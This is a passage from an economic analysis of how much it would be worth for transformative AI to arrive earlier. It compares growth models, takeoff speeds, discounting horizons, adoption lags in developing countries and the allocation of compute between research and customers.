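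The result is of the same order of magnitude as the "bit over $100T" in the Manifold comment, but the match is partly coincidence. The commenter expected world output to grow several times over before AGI would otherwise have arrived, while in the base case it grows only by a factor of 2.3. Output takes almost seven years to quadruple, and with a seven-year arrival gap and the same stopping rule, the gain would be about $530 trillion.

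### Counting on to year 25

Stopping at year 5 leaves out everything that happens after AI arrives on the late path. To include it, we assume that growth on the late path also climbs, starting in year 5 and reaching 30 percent in year 10. From then on, both paths grow at the same rate. No other input changes.

| Last year counted (H) | Early output, multiple of today's | Gain in years of present output | Gain in dollars |
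|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | $165 trillion |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 | $1.7 quadrillion |
| 15 | 46 | 59 | $7.6 quadrillion |
| 20 | 205 | 219 | $28 quadrillion |
| 25 | 921 | 777 | $99 quadrillion |

For the same AI and the same delay, the gain counted to year 25 is 600 times larger than the gain counted to year 5.

Ord's explanation is the clearest. Suppose that all progress happens some period earlier while the end date stays the same. The world then skips one period at the start, at today's level, and gains one at the end, at the final level. Everything in between happens in both cases, so the change in total value is the value of the added period minus that of the skipped one, however the path rises and falls. Ord applies this to the undiscounted value of humanity's whole future, but the same calculation works for discounted output.

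With the count stopping at year 25, the early path gets to 25 years after the arrival of AI, and the late path only to 20. The gain has three parts:

- The early path's last five years, which the late path never reaches before the count stops, are worth $96.3 quadrillion.
- The late path's first five years, which consist of ordinary output that the early path skips, are worth $0.6 quadrillion. This comes off the gain.
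- Both paths include the first 20 years after AI arrives. Having them five years sooner is worth $3.7 quadrillion, after allowing for the growth that the late path had while it waited.

Almost all of the $99 quadrillion is therefore output from years 20 to 25 on the early path, when the world produces several hundred times as much as it does now. If the count stops at year 5, the five years counted are the takeoff. Output in those years is worth $774 trillion, compared with $609 trillion for five years of ordinary output, and the difference is the base-case figure of $165 trillion.

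A different stopping rule confirms this. If we count 20 years from AI's arrival on each path, we stop at year 20 on the early path and year 25 on the late one. The last slice then disappears, and the gain falls to $3.1 quadrillion. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, argues that models with an endless future hide this issue. Moving such a path forward always brings more of it into view, so the modeller never has to ask what happens at the end.

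The total can level off as the horizon lengthens if the boost is temporary. Suppose that growth on each path drops back to 3 percent 20 years after AI arrives on that path. The early path slows in year 20, and the late path keeps growing at 30 percent until it catches up in year 25. The gain is $49 quadrillion for any horizon from year 25 onwards, even though growth was six times the discount rate for most of the first 25 years.

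The choice of compounding convention also matters more over 25 years. If the 3, 5 and 30 percent rates compound once a year, the five-year result falls only from $165 trillion to $139 trillion, but the 25-year result falls by more than half, to $47 quadrillion.

The horizon also determines which year of delay costs the most. If the calculation always stops when AI arrives on the late path, the first year of delay costs about $1 trillion and the fifth adds $86 trillion, because the early path is growing faster by then. With a fixed 25-year horizon, the first year costs $32 quadrillion and the fifth adds only $11 quadrillion, because a path that is already well behind has less output to lose. Coefficient Giving's figure of $42.6 trillion for a year of faster adoption is the value of cutting a ten-year delay to nine. Averaged over all ten years, the same model gives $125 trillion a year.

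Latham-Proença offers the most defensible rule for choosing H, which is to stop at T + N, when the late path's takeoff is complete. At that point the ratio between the paths has just reached its final value, and the model provides little information about later years. In the base case that is year 10, and the gain is $1.7 quadrillion. Stopping at year 5 leaves out the late path's whole takeoff, during which the ratio rises from about 2 to 3.9, while continuing to year 25 mostly adds the assumption that 30 percent growth lasts another 15 years. Even with this rule, Latham-Proença calls the note's central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

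## How much faster the economy grows after arrival

The base case assumes that growth climbs to 30 percent a year. That number comes from a definition in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, where Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30 percent, and then ask whether AI could cause it. The other common benchmark, 18 percent, comes from a model simple enough to rebuild in a few lines.

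A valuation also depends on how long fast growth lasts. AI could raise output once by a fixed proportion, speed up growth for a few decades, or speed it up permanently. The first two are hard to tell apart while they are happening, because a one-off rise spread over ten years also looks like fast growth. A forecast of 15 percent growth in 2030 is compatible with all three.

### When machines can do every task

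More machines alone can't keep today's economy growing for long. Giving each worker a second machine adds less output than giving them the first, because the same person has to run both. Investment can add machines as fast as people are willing to save, but the number of workers rises only with population. This limit disappears if machines can do everything workers do, including building and running other machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in more machines.

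Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, write output in such an economy as

Y = A × (K + L)

where K is capital (machines, computers, buildings), L is labour and A is the yearly output of one unit of either. As K grows, L stops mattering. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, so a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Ten cents' worth of the capital wears out, which leaves a net return of 40 percent.

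Growth then depends on how much of that return people reinvest. In the standard model of saving, people postpone more consumption when the return is high, and less when they are impatient or when extra consumption will mean little to their richer future selves. The resulting growth rate is

g = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

Here ρ is impatience, or pure time preference, and η is the curvature of utility. In Korinek and Suh's formula, δ is the depreciation of capital, but many writers on discounting use it for pure time preference.

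Growth of 18 percent requires the model's households to invest 56 percent of output, with 20 percent replacing worn-out capital and 36 percent adding to it. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that investment is 20 percent of GDP in their model of the American economy. Investing 20 percent in Korinek and Suh's automated economy would only replace worn-out capital, so growth would be zero. The growth rate is also sensitive to A. It is 13 percent if A is 0.4, and reaching 30 percent requires an A of 0.74.

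The 18 percent growth lasts forever in this model, even without any improvement in technology. Korinek and Suh also try a version in which production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Each new machine then adds less than the one before, and the economy eventually stagnates. Fast growth is therefore temporary in this version, and the model doesn't indicate how long it would last.

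Erdil and Besiroglu get to 30 percent with ordinary saving because they treat AI workers as something an economy can buy cheaply. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent if the cost of one AI worker is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. From 2023 hardware prices and a best guess of the human brain's computing speed, they put that cost at about $15,000. Investing 20 percent of output is then enough, or 40 percent if the hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year. They leave out the cost of bodies. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment share would be 83 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to get cheaper as production expands, and plenty of work needs no body. But the calculation works much better for office work than for construction.

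Some estimates are higher still. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs and doubles their number every year. He estimates that doubling the labour force each year would by itself raise output by a third annually, though the standard formula gives 59 percent if labour earns two thirds of income, as he assumes. Capital would grow too, and he expects output to double roughly every year until land, energy and minerals limit growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its capital about once a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes that production concentrates on the industries most useful for making more machines, and an economy that also has to house and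 entertain people would grow more slowly.

### When machines also do the research

In a literature review, Trammell and Korinek distinguish AI that lets capital "self-replicate" from AI that lets it "self-improve". The models above mostly concern self-replication. If AI also does research, each generation of machines can be better than the last, and growth may keep accelerating.

Erdil and Besiroglu explain why. In standard models of research, doubling both capital and knowledge more than doubles output. Population normally limits the effect, because research needs researchers. Once output can buy researchers as well as machines, output follows

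dY/dt ∝ Y^c

with c greater than 1. If c were exactly 1, growth would be constant. Above 1, the growth rate rises with output, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. A real economy would run into physical limits first. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against the acceleration, but with the best available estimates of that effect c stays above 1 even if doubling capital alone raises output by only 60 percent.

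Their third, more modest argument is that if AI automates a large part of the economy within a few years, output has to jump within those years, even if growth is ordinary afterwards. This temporary boost needs neither endless copying nor automated research. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Three years of AI progress have made their timing out of date, but their main reservation still applies, because the prediction extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

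The research group Epoch AI has since built GATE, a model of AI automation for economists and AI practitioners. Potlogea and Ho, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth surges in the model more easily than expected and that the results support much larger investments, which leaves them moderately optimistic. A surge is evidence for at least a temporary boost, but it doesn't settle whether growth stays high once there is nothing left to automate.

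RAND's simulation produces much lower estimates on average. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them in both production and research. Sytsma ran the model many times for 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions. Annual growth in Agent World is 3.8 percentage points higher on average, and 2.6 points higher in the median run. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

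Sytsma also reports that Agent World's output is about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045, although an advantage of 3.8 points a year compounds to only 2.1 times over 20 years. A few extreme runs, some with output several orders of magnitude larger, account for most of this difference. The 3.8-point average combines two quite different outcomes and describes neither well. Where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the growth advantage exceeds 25 points by 2045, while partial replacement adds far less.

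### The tasks that stay human

A hospital with instant, perfect diagnoses but the same number of nurses can't treat many more patients. Jones and Tonetti build their model around "weak links" like the nurses in this example. Their effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited.

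Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies the formula to three cases. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
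| Everything except 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinitely good AI for all cognitive work would therefore raise output by about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18). This is a one-time increase, equal to about six years of ordinary growth. Korinek and Suh's figure happens to be similar, but it is an annual growth rate.

The 19 percent is probably too low even if σ is right, because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive as before, output would rise by almost 80 percent. That is optimistic, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

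The tasks that are never automated determine the long-run growth rate. If these are 5 percent of all tasks, automating the rest gives a one-off rise in output, by a factor of 3.6 at Jones and Tonetti's value of σ. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. They put that rate at 0.5 percent a year, which is slower than growth today.

They also simulate how growth changes over time when AI helps produce new ideas. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace of the American private sector since 1950, about 3.6 percent a year. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percent a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and becomes infinite around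 2060, if people eventually hand over every task to machines.

In the slower version, the paths with full and partial automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, even though full automation ends in explosive growth and partial automation in growth of half a percent. Someone who saw growth accelerate on either path would not know for decades whether the boost was temporary.

These simulations rely on weak historical evidence about which tasks firms had automated in each period. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower figure for how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percent a year to 0.1 percent.

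A bigger problem is that past automation may be a poor guide to AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The computer-industry version is an attempt to address this, but even there automation proceeds task by task over decades. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), McCluskey argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. He therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent in 2040, while Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent. McCluskey's pause estimate also assumed 30 percent growth by 2040.

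Cunningham replies that he defines AGI as AI and robots that can do every task any human can do, so if a bottleneck remains that only people can clear, AGI has not arrived. Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this, since growth in it explodes once the last weak link is gone. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) puts the requirement at automating the "vast majority" of weak links. Korinek and Suh also assume complementary tasks, with a σ of 0.5, and still get 18 percent growth because they let machines do all of them. So there is less disagreement about the theory than the forecasts suggest. People disagree mainly about how soon the last tasks will be automated, and whether they will be at all.

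Some tasks could stay human because people may want a human priest, judge or teacher even when a machine does the job equally well. Cunningham answers that output of everything else would still double every year, and that for two centuries people have replaced local tailors and musicians with factories and recordings. This is right about quantities, but GDP measures value. If spending shifts towards human services as machine-made goods become nearly free, measured growth slows even while factories produce huge quantities of goods.

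### What forecasters expect

Jones and Korinek reach very different conclusions in their separate work, but both contributed to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for the United States. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents these scenarios without assigning them probabilities. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth has reached 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

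That 15 percent is best read as the pace of a one-time rise in output that is still under way. In the model, AI automates only cognitive work, so the boost to growth would fade as the cognitive tasks left to automate ran out, unless robots then took over physical ones. The projection ends in 2030 largely because the model leaves out robotics.

In these scenarios, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme case, because research still needs physical work such as running experiments. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. Their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce the explosive acceleration in Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), a paper on research-driven growth. The two papers share an author, Korinek, and their results differ because the models include different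 feedback loops and cover different lengths of time. Ignoring automated research is safer in a five-year estimate than in a 25-year one.

Investment is another source of evidence. The five largest American builders of AI infrastructure spent $381 billion on capital projects in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) conclude that for such spending to break even, productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7, which would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If they include a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years, the addition reaches as much as 58 points. For the years after 2030, they infer from share prices a 4 percent chance of another boom each year, and expect long-run growth of about 7 percent.

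Each boom is a one-time rise, but repeated booms keep average growth high. Permanent growth of 7 percent would also exceed the base case's 5 percent discount rate, so the gain would have no finite present value unless the calculation stopped at a fixed date.

The method measures what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. AI investment in 2026 is already well above telecoms investment, as a share of the economy, at the peak of the late-1990s boom, which ended in a crash. The Associated Press reports that the IMF's October forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. The forecast puts American growth at 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027.

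The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but doubt that growth will reach 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They suggest first picturing the future size of the economy, then working out the growth rate needed to reach it. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold grows by 16.6 percent. Few people imagine that income in 2041 will be ten times today's, let alone 46 times, the level the base case reaches after 15 years.

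They list five conditions for double-digit growth and argue that all of them have to hold:

- automation is fast and covers the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates
- somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

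The last condition is too strict. Korinek and Suh reach 18 percent growth without technological progress, because building more machines is enough when machines can do everything. The investment condition deserves more attention than it usually gets, because 18 percent growth requires the economy to invest more than half of its output. Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year up to 2033. They could win that bet by a wide margin and still be wrong about 4 to 5 percent growth.

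The lowest estimate in the range comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. A Princeton (2026) summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom gives Acemoglu's 2025 figure as 0.5 percent, which suggests he has lowered his estimate. His figure is low because he expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output. He thinks tasks such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class lack the clear measures of success that AI needs to learn from.

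Bloom and his coauthors surveyed 6,000 executives, who reported little effect from AI on productivity over the past three years but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. Even from a starting rate of 1 percent a year, that would add 3 percent over the three years, several times Acemoglu's total for a decade. But Acemoglu's estimate is for AI that affects 5 percent of output, which isn't transformative by any of the usual definitions. The estimate therefore belongs in baseline growth, as a guess at what existing tools add before transformative AI arrives.

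AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts 25-fold apart, but it compares Korinek's yearly rate of 18 percent with Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.71 percent. Ten years at 18 percent would raise output by 423 percent, about 600 times Acemoglu's figure. The article's explanation of the gap is sounder. Earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity made economies permanently richer but did not permanently raise their growth rate, and the disagreement is over whether AI will do so by taking over the production of ideas. In May the article put the sceptics ahead "on points", citing slow adoption and no visible rise in scientific productivity.

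Most professional forecasters expect little acceleration. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, alongside substantial advances in AI by 2030. When told to assume that AI and robots surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected growth up to 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow progress. Cunningham finds these conditional forecasts harder to explain than the unconditional ones, and they are hard to reconcile with any of the models of full automation, including Jones and Tonetti's.

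The table sorts the estimates by what happens to growth after transformative AI arrives. Where a paper doesn't state this, the last column gives what its model implies.

| Estimate | Result | Kind of rise |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | Lasting, or temporary if land or materials run short |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Over 30% a year | Lasting or accelerating with cheap AI workers and researchers, temporary if only a burst of automation |
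| Potlogea and Ho | Growth surges more easily than expected | At least a temporary boost |
| Sytsma | 3.8 points a year more | Lasting up to 2045 |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% by 2075, or infinite around 2060 | Accelerating, but temporary if some tasks stay human |
| Korinek and colleagues | Output up 1.6% to 32% by 2030 | One-off |
| Wachter and Wachter | About 7% a year in the long run | Repeated one-off rises |
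| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | Boost for 10–15 years, no claim beyond |
| Acemoglu | 0.5–0.7% over ten years | One-off |

Which row to use depends on what "arrival" means. The AI Futures Project's dates are for AI that can automate all white-collar work. For that event, the weak-link formula supports a one-off rise of roughly 19 to 80 percent at a σ of 0.3, and more if tasks substitute for each other more easily. If the American shares held worldwide, getting such a rise one year earlier would be worth about $24 trillion to $100 trillion. Growth of 18 or 30 percent applies to a later event, when robots can also do physical work. Even then, there is little support for permanent growth at those rates, because growth eventually slows in every model that includes a scarce input.

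The base-case estimate depends heavily on the growth rate chosen. With the count stopping at year 5 and the other inputs unchanged, the gain is $165 trillion if growth climbs to 30 percent, $83 trillion if it climbs to 18 percent, and $7.5 trillion if it climbs to Moll and Imas's 4.5 percent.

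## How fast the economy takes off

The five-year takeoff in the base case comes from the Manifold comment. Published forecasts of AI takeoff are often shorter, at a year or two, but most of them describe what AI can do, and economic output takes longer to respond.

### Capability comes first

The AI Futures Project's post *How to pace the US frontier* uses 1.5 years, "for the sake of example", as the time from an AI that fully automates coding (the Automated Coder) to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Top-Expert-Dominating AI). This assumes that nobody slows development down. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the figure agrees with the group's actual forecasts, whose medians for this period range from 9 to 18 months. The same forecasts give a 10 percent chance that it takes longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending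 on the forecast.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how the stretch could be so short. Once AI writes all the code, a company can run experiments faster. AI then has to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the group calls research taste. After that, AI can improve itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise the takeoff stalls until more computing power becomes available.

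All of this can happen inside AI companies and their data centres. The model leaves out hardware production and the automation of the wider economy, which have longer lead times than software. Eli Lifland thinks a year might still be enough for them to make a substantial difference to the speed of AI progress, mainly by supplying more hardware if software progress stalls. But that doesn't mean the world economy could be growing at 30 percent after a year.

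Latham-Proença estimates that the economic takeoff would take 15 years, but holds this figure "loosely" and tests a range from 5 to 30. AI research and software-heavy industries could change within a few years. Building factories and power stations, changing regulations and reorganising firms would take roughly another decade. These phases overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total. The estimate is a judgement about construction and institutions, and nobody has data on an economy automating all its work. Still, 15 years is easier to defend than five for any takeoff that includes physical work.

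Economic growth may have barely changed by the day AI first outperforms every expert. An estimator who takes the arrival date from a capability forecast should therefore treat that date as the start of the takeoff, not the end.

### The shape of the climb

Growth could rise at once, in a straight line or along an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The table compares these paths using the base-case inputs. In the last row, the S-curve applies to the share of tasks that machines do, and growth is calculated from that share using a rule from Latham-Proença's model, which the next part explains.

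| How growth goes from 3% to 30% | Output in year 5, multiple of today's | Gain counted to year 5 | Gain counted to year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4.5 | $666 trillion | $4.0 quadrillion |
| Straight line over five years | 2.3 | $165 trillion | $1.7 quadrillion |
| S-curve in growth over five years | 2.3 | $149 trillion | $1.7 quadrillion |
| S-curve in automation over five years | 2.0 | $101 trillion | $1.5 quadrillion |

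Leaving out the takeoff quadruples the gain to year 5, which is why examples with an instant jump give such large numbers. Whether growth rises in a straight line or an S-curve matters much less. A symmetrical S-curve falls behind the line in the first half and makes up the lost growth in the second, so both reach the same output in year 5.

The length of the takeoff matters more than its exact shape, but the direction of the effect depends on how the horizon is set. If the straight-line climb takes 15 years instead of five, the gain to year 5 falls from $165 trillion to $48 trillion, and the gain to year 25 falls from $99 quadrillion to $25 quadrillion. But if the count stops when the late path's takeoff is complete (T + N), the slower takeoff appears to raise the gain from $1.7 quadrillion to $6.9 quadrillion, because the count now runs to year 20 instead of year 10. A comparison of fast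 and slow takeoffs therefore has to use the same horizon for both.

### A fifteen-year takeoff in developing countries

Latham-Proença's model, which Coefficient Giving published in August 2026, is the closest published calculation to the one in this report. It treats the economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall steadily, so machines take over the easy tasks first and the hard ones last. If most tasks are moderately difficult, with a few very easy and a few very hard, the automated share of tasks follows an S-curve over time.

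Let u be the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over after t years. In the central case,

u = [S(6(t/T − 1/2)) − S(−3)] / [S(3) − S(−3)]

where S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the standard S-shaped function. Subtracting S(−3) and dividing by the range make u start at exactly 0 and reach exactly 1 in year T. Growth g then follows from

g + d = (g0 + d)^(1 − u) × (g1 + d)^u

where d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Latham-Proença uses 5 percent for d, 2 percent for baseline growth in the leading economies and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent for growth under full automation. Each further tenth of the tasks multiplies g + d by about 1.13, so the last tasks add more growth than the first.

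| Year | Share of human tasks automated | Growth in the model | Growth on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 24% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 7.5 | 50% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 76% | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| 15 | 100% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

Five years into this takeoff, machines have taken over a quarter of human work, but growth is only 4.4 percent. The rule linking automation to growth is an approximation. Latham-Proença fixes the two end points, joins them with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and says that the task model alone doesn't imply that line.

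The calculation then applies this takeoff to developing countries outside China, with and without the ten-year lag. Their average income starts at $4,200 a year and would grow by 2.5 percent a year without AI. The calculation stops after 25 years, when the delayed takeoff is complete. At that point, average income is about $108,000 without the lag and $22,000 with it.

Coefficient Giving offers several reasons for the lag, including that machines save less money where wages are low. If a robot doing one person's job costs $50,000 a year, an employer in Seattle who pays $65,000 for that work saves $15,000, while an employer in Lilongwe who pays $2,000 loses $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, and have less reliable power and fewer engineers. In the model, the lag is how long it takes for falling machine costs to make up for these disadvantages. If machines are ten times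 less competitive with local labour than in the leading economies, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is 3 × log2(10), or about ten years.

The ten-year figure has some historical support. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Latham-Proença reads their data as showing that slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years later than fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years later. The rest of the ten years allows for poor countries using a new technology less heavily once they have it.

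The discounted income shortfall from the ten-year lag is $1.25 quadrillion, and cutting the lag to nine years recovers $42.6 trillion of it. The model also measures the gain in Coefficient Giving's units, written CG$. The funder counts a 1 percent rise in one person's income for one year as CG$500, whatever that person's income. By this measure, the loss from the ten-year lag is CG$6.14 quadrillion, and the one-year improvement is worth CG$381 trillion. The funder values saving a life at CG$3.3 million, so the one-year improvement is worth as much as saving 115 million lives.

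The welfare figure of CG$381 trillion is about nine times the dollar figure of $42.6 trillion for the same one-year improvement, partly because it gives more weight to an extra dollar that goes to someone poor. For a person on $4,200 a year, $42 is a 1 percent rise, so each dollar is worth about CG$12. The dollar figure also discounts future income at 4 percent a year, while the welfare figure doesn't discount.

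Latham-Proença tests the welfare result against different takeoff lengths, holding the horizon at 25 years. The dollar column shows the same test for discounted income, with population growth of 1.2 percent a year, an assumption that reproduces the published $1.25 quadrillion.

| Takeoff length | Welfare cost of a ten-year lag | Discounted income shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | CG$9.00 quadrillion | $3.5 quadrillion |
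| 15 years | CG$6.14 quadrillion | $1.25 quadrillion |
| 30 years | CG$2.43 quadrillion | $0.24 quadrillion |

Lengthening the takeoff from five years to 30 reduces the welfare loss by a factor of less than four, but the dollar shortfall by a factor of about 14. A fast takeoff makes people on the early path very rich by year 25, and the dollar sum includes all of their extra income at full value, while the welfare measure includes only percentage differences. A good estimate of takeoff length therefore matters more for the dollar figure than for the welfare figure.

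The most questionable assumption is that poor countries eventually get the whole boost. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions. AI could also automate the low-wage export work that let a few poor countries catch up. Coefficient Giving accepts that a fixed lag is probably too optimistic. A permanently smaller boost would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but cutting the lag by a year would then close less of it.

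### From faster adoption to earlier invention

Latham-Proença's figures measure the value of poorer countries adopting AI sooner once it has been invented, not the value of inventing it sooner. A new power grid in Zambia could shorten the adoption lag without affecting when AI is invented, and a faster training run in California could bring the invention forward but leave the lag unchanged.

The late paths also differ in who waits. In Latham-Proença's case, developing countries wait while rich ones automate. The waiting countries could buy cheap goods from the automated economies, but investors might also move money out of them to build machines in rich countries. The model leaves out both effects. If the invention itself comes late, every country waits, and neither effect occurs until AI arrives.

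The method carries over, because both calculations compare a path with a copy of itself that gets the boost N years later. In both, the ratio between the two paths settles at exp(BN). The 15-year takeoff also carries over, since it describes the leading economies.

The totals do not carry over, but the same takeoff can be applied to the whole world. Suppose world output starts at $128 trillion with 3 percent baseline growth, and AI raises growth by as much as 16 percentage points over 15 years, following Latham-Proença's curve. With the base case's five-year arrival gap and 5 percent discount rate, the gain counting only through year 5 is about $7 trillion, compared with $165 trillion in the base case. By year 20, when the late path's takeoff is complete, the gain is about $1.5 quadrillion.

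If takeoff is slow, almost all of the gain comes after AI arrives on the late path, so an estimate that stops counting at that date leaves it out.

### Whether a late start brings a steeper takeoff

So far, we have assumed that the economy takes off equally fast on the early and late paths. The late takeoff could be faster, because chips keep accumulating during the wait. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much this could help an AI company.

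In Gan's model, progress depends on the best model a company has and on the computing power it uses for capability research. Let K(t) be the company's total computing power, growing at a rate G, and let x be the share that goes to capability research. A company that starts w months late can shrink that share to x × exp(−Gw), because

x × exp(−Gw) × K(w + t) = x × K(t)

The left side is the late company's research computing power t months after it starts, and the right side is the same quantity for a company that started on time. They are equal at every stage, so the late company reaches every milestone exactly w months behind. Gan calls this the replay identity. In the paper's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, doubling every six months, so a company that waits a year can repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

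The company can also use the extra computing power to go faster. If it waits a year and then keeps half its computing power on capability research, it finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without waiting. Going from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts then takes about 11 months instead of 18.

Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does with it. This is reasonable for a one-year wait, because companies order chips and data centres well in advance. Over five years, a company that couldn't train new models would probably buy fewer chips.

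Other kinds of capital grow much more slowly. If factories, power stations and transport grow in line with ordinary output, there will be only about 16 percent more of them after five years. The late path could therefore have a much steeper takeoff in capability but only a slightly steeper one in output. Robots may be an exception, because if they keep improving before better AI arrives, firms could put that AI to physical work sooner after it arrives.

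Most of the gain would remain even if the late takeoff were much steeper. In the base case counted to year 10, the gain is $1.7 quadrillion when both takeoffs last five years. It falls to $1.6 quadrillion if the late takeoff lasts two and a half years, and to $1.3 quadrillion if growth on the late path jumps to 30 percent on the day AI arrives. By that day, the early path has had five years of extra growth, and the faster late takeoff makes up only part of the difference. The gain counted to year 5 stays at $165 trillion because the late takeoff hasn't begun by then.

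### Slow redeployment of computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that the loss from delay is larger when computing power shifts slowly from research to customers. One might expect a slow response to AI to reduce that loss, because there is less to lose in the first years.

In this model, the company uses half of its computing power for capability research until AI outperforms top experts. It then no longer needs that research, so customers' share of the computing power rises to 95 percent. If this shift is immediate and the amount of safety research is the same as in Gan's main comparison, reaching that point a month earlier gives customers extra services equal to 64 percent of a month's services at the level just before it. If the shift takes between 6 and 24 months, the gain rises to between 73 and 116 percent.

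Finishing a month earlier brings every later step of the shift forward by a month. The later steps are worth more because the company has more computing power by then. After discounting, the value of serving customers with a given share of computing power grows by 5.5 percent a month. Gan's services are an index of computing power and model quality, so this rate doesn't translate into growth in world output.

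The result depends on that fast growth. With 3 percent baseline growth and a 5 percent discount rate, getting a one-off doubling of world output a year earlier is worth about $127 trillion if output doubles at once, and about $115 trillion if the extra output phases in evenly over ten years. The later steps are worth slightly less because the discount rate now exceeds the growth rate, so a slower phase-in slightly reduces the cost of delay.

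Delay also loses less when the capacity to use AI grows on a fixed schedule, regardless of when AI arrives. If a country's new power stations will open in 2032 either way, AI that arrives in 2030 will have to run without their electricity for two years. In the extreme case in Gan's model, where customers can never use more than their original 45 percent share, finishing a month earlier adds only 13 percent of a month's services. The loss from delay therefore depends partly on what has to wait for AI. Companies are already building data centres and the power supply for them, and that work can continue during a delay. Few investors will build factories for robots that don't yet work, so a delay in AI is more likely to delay those factories.

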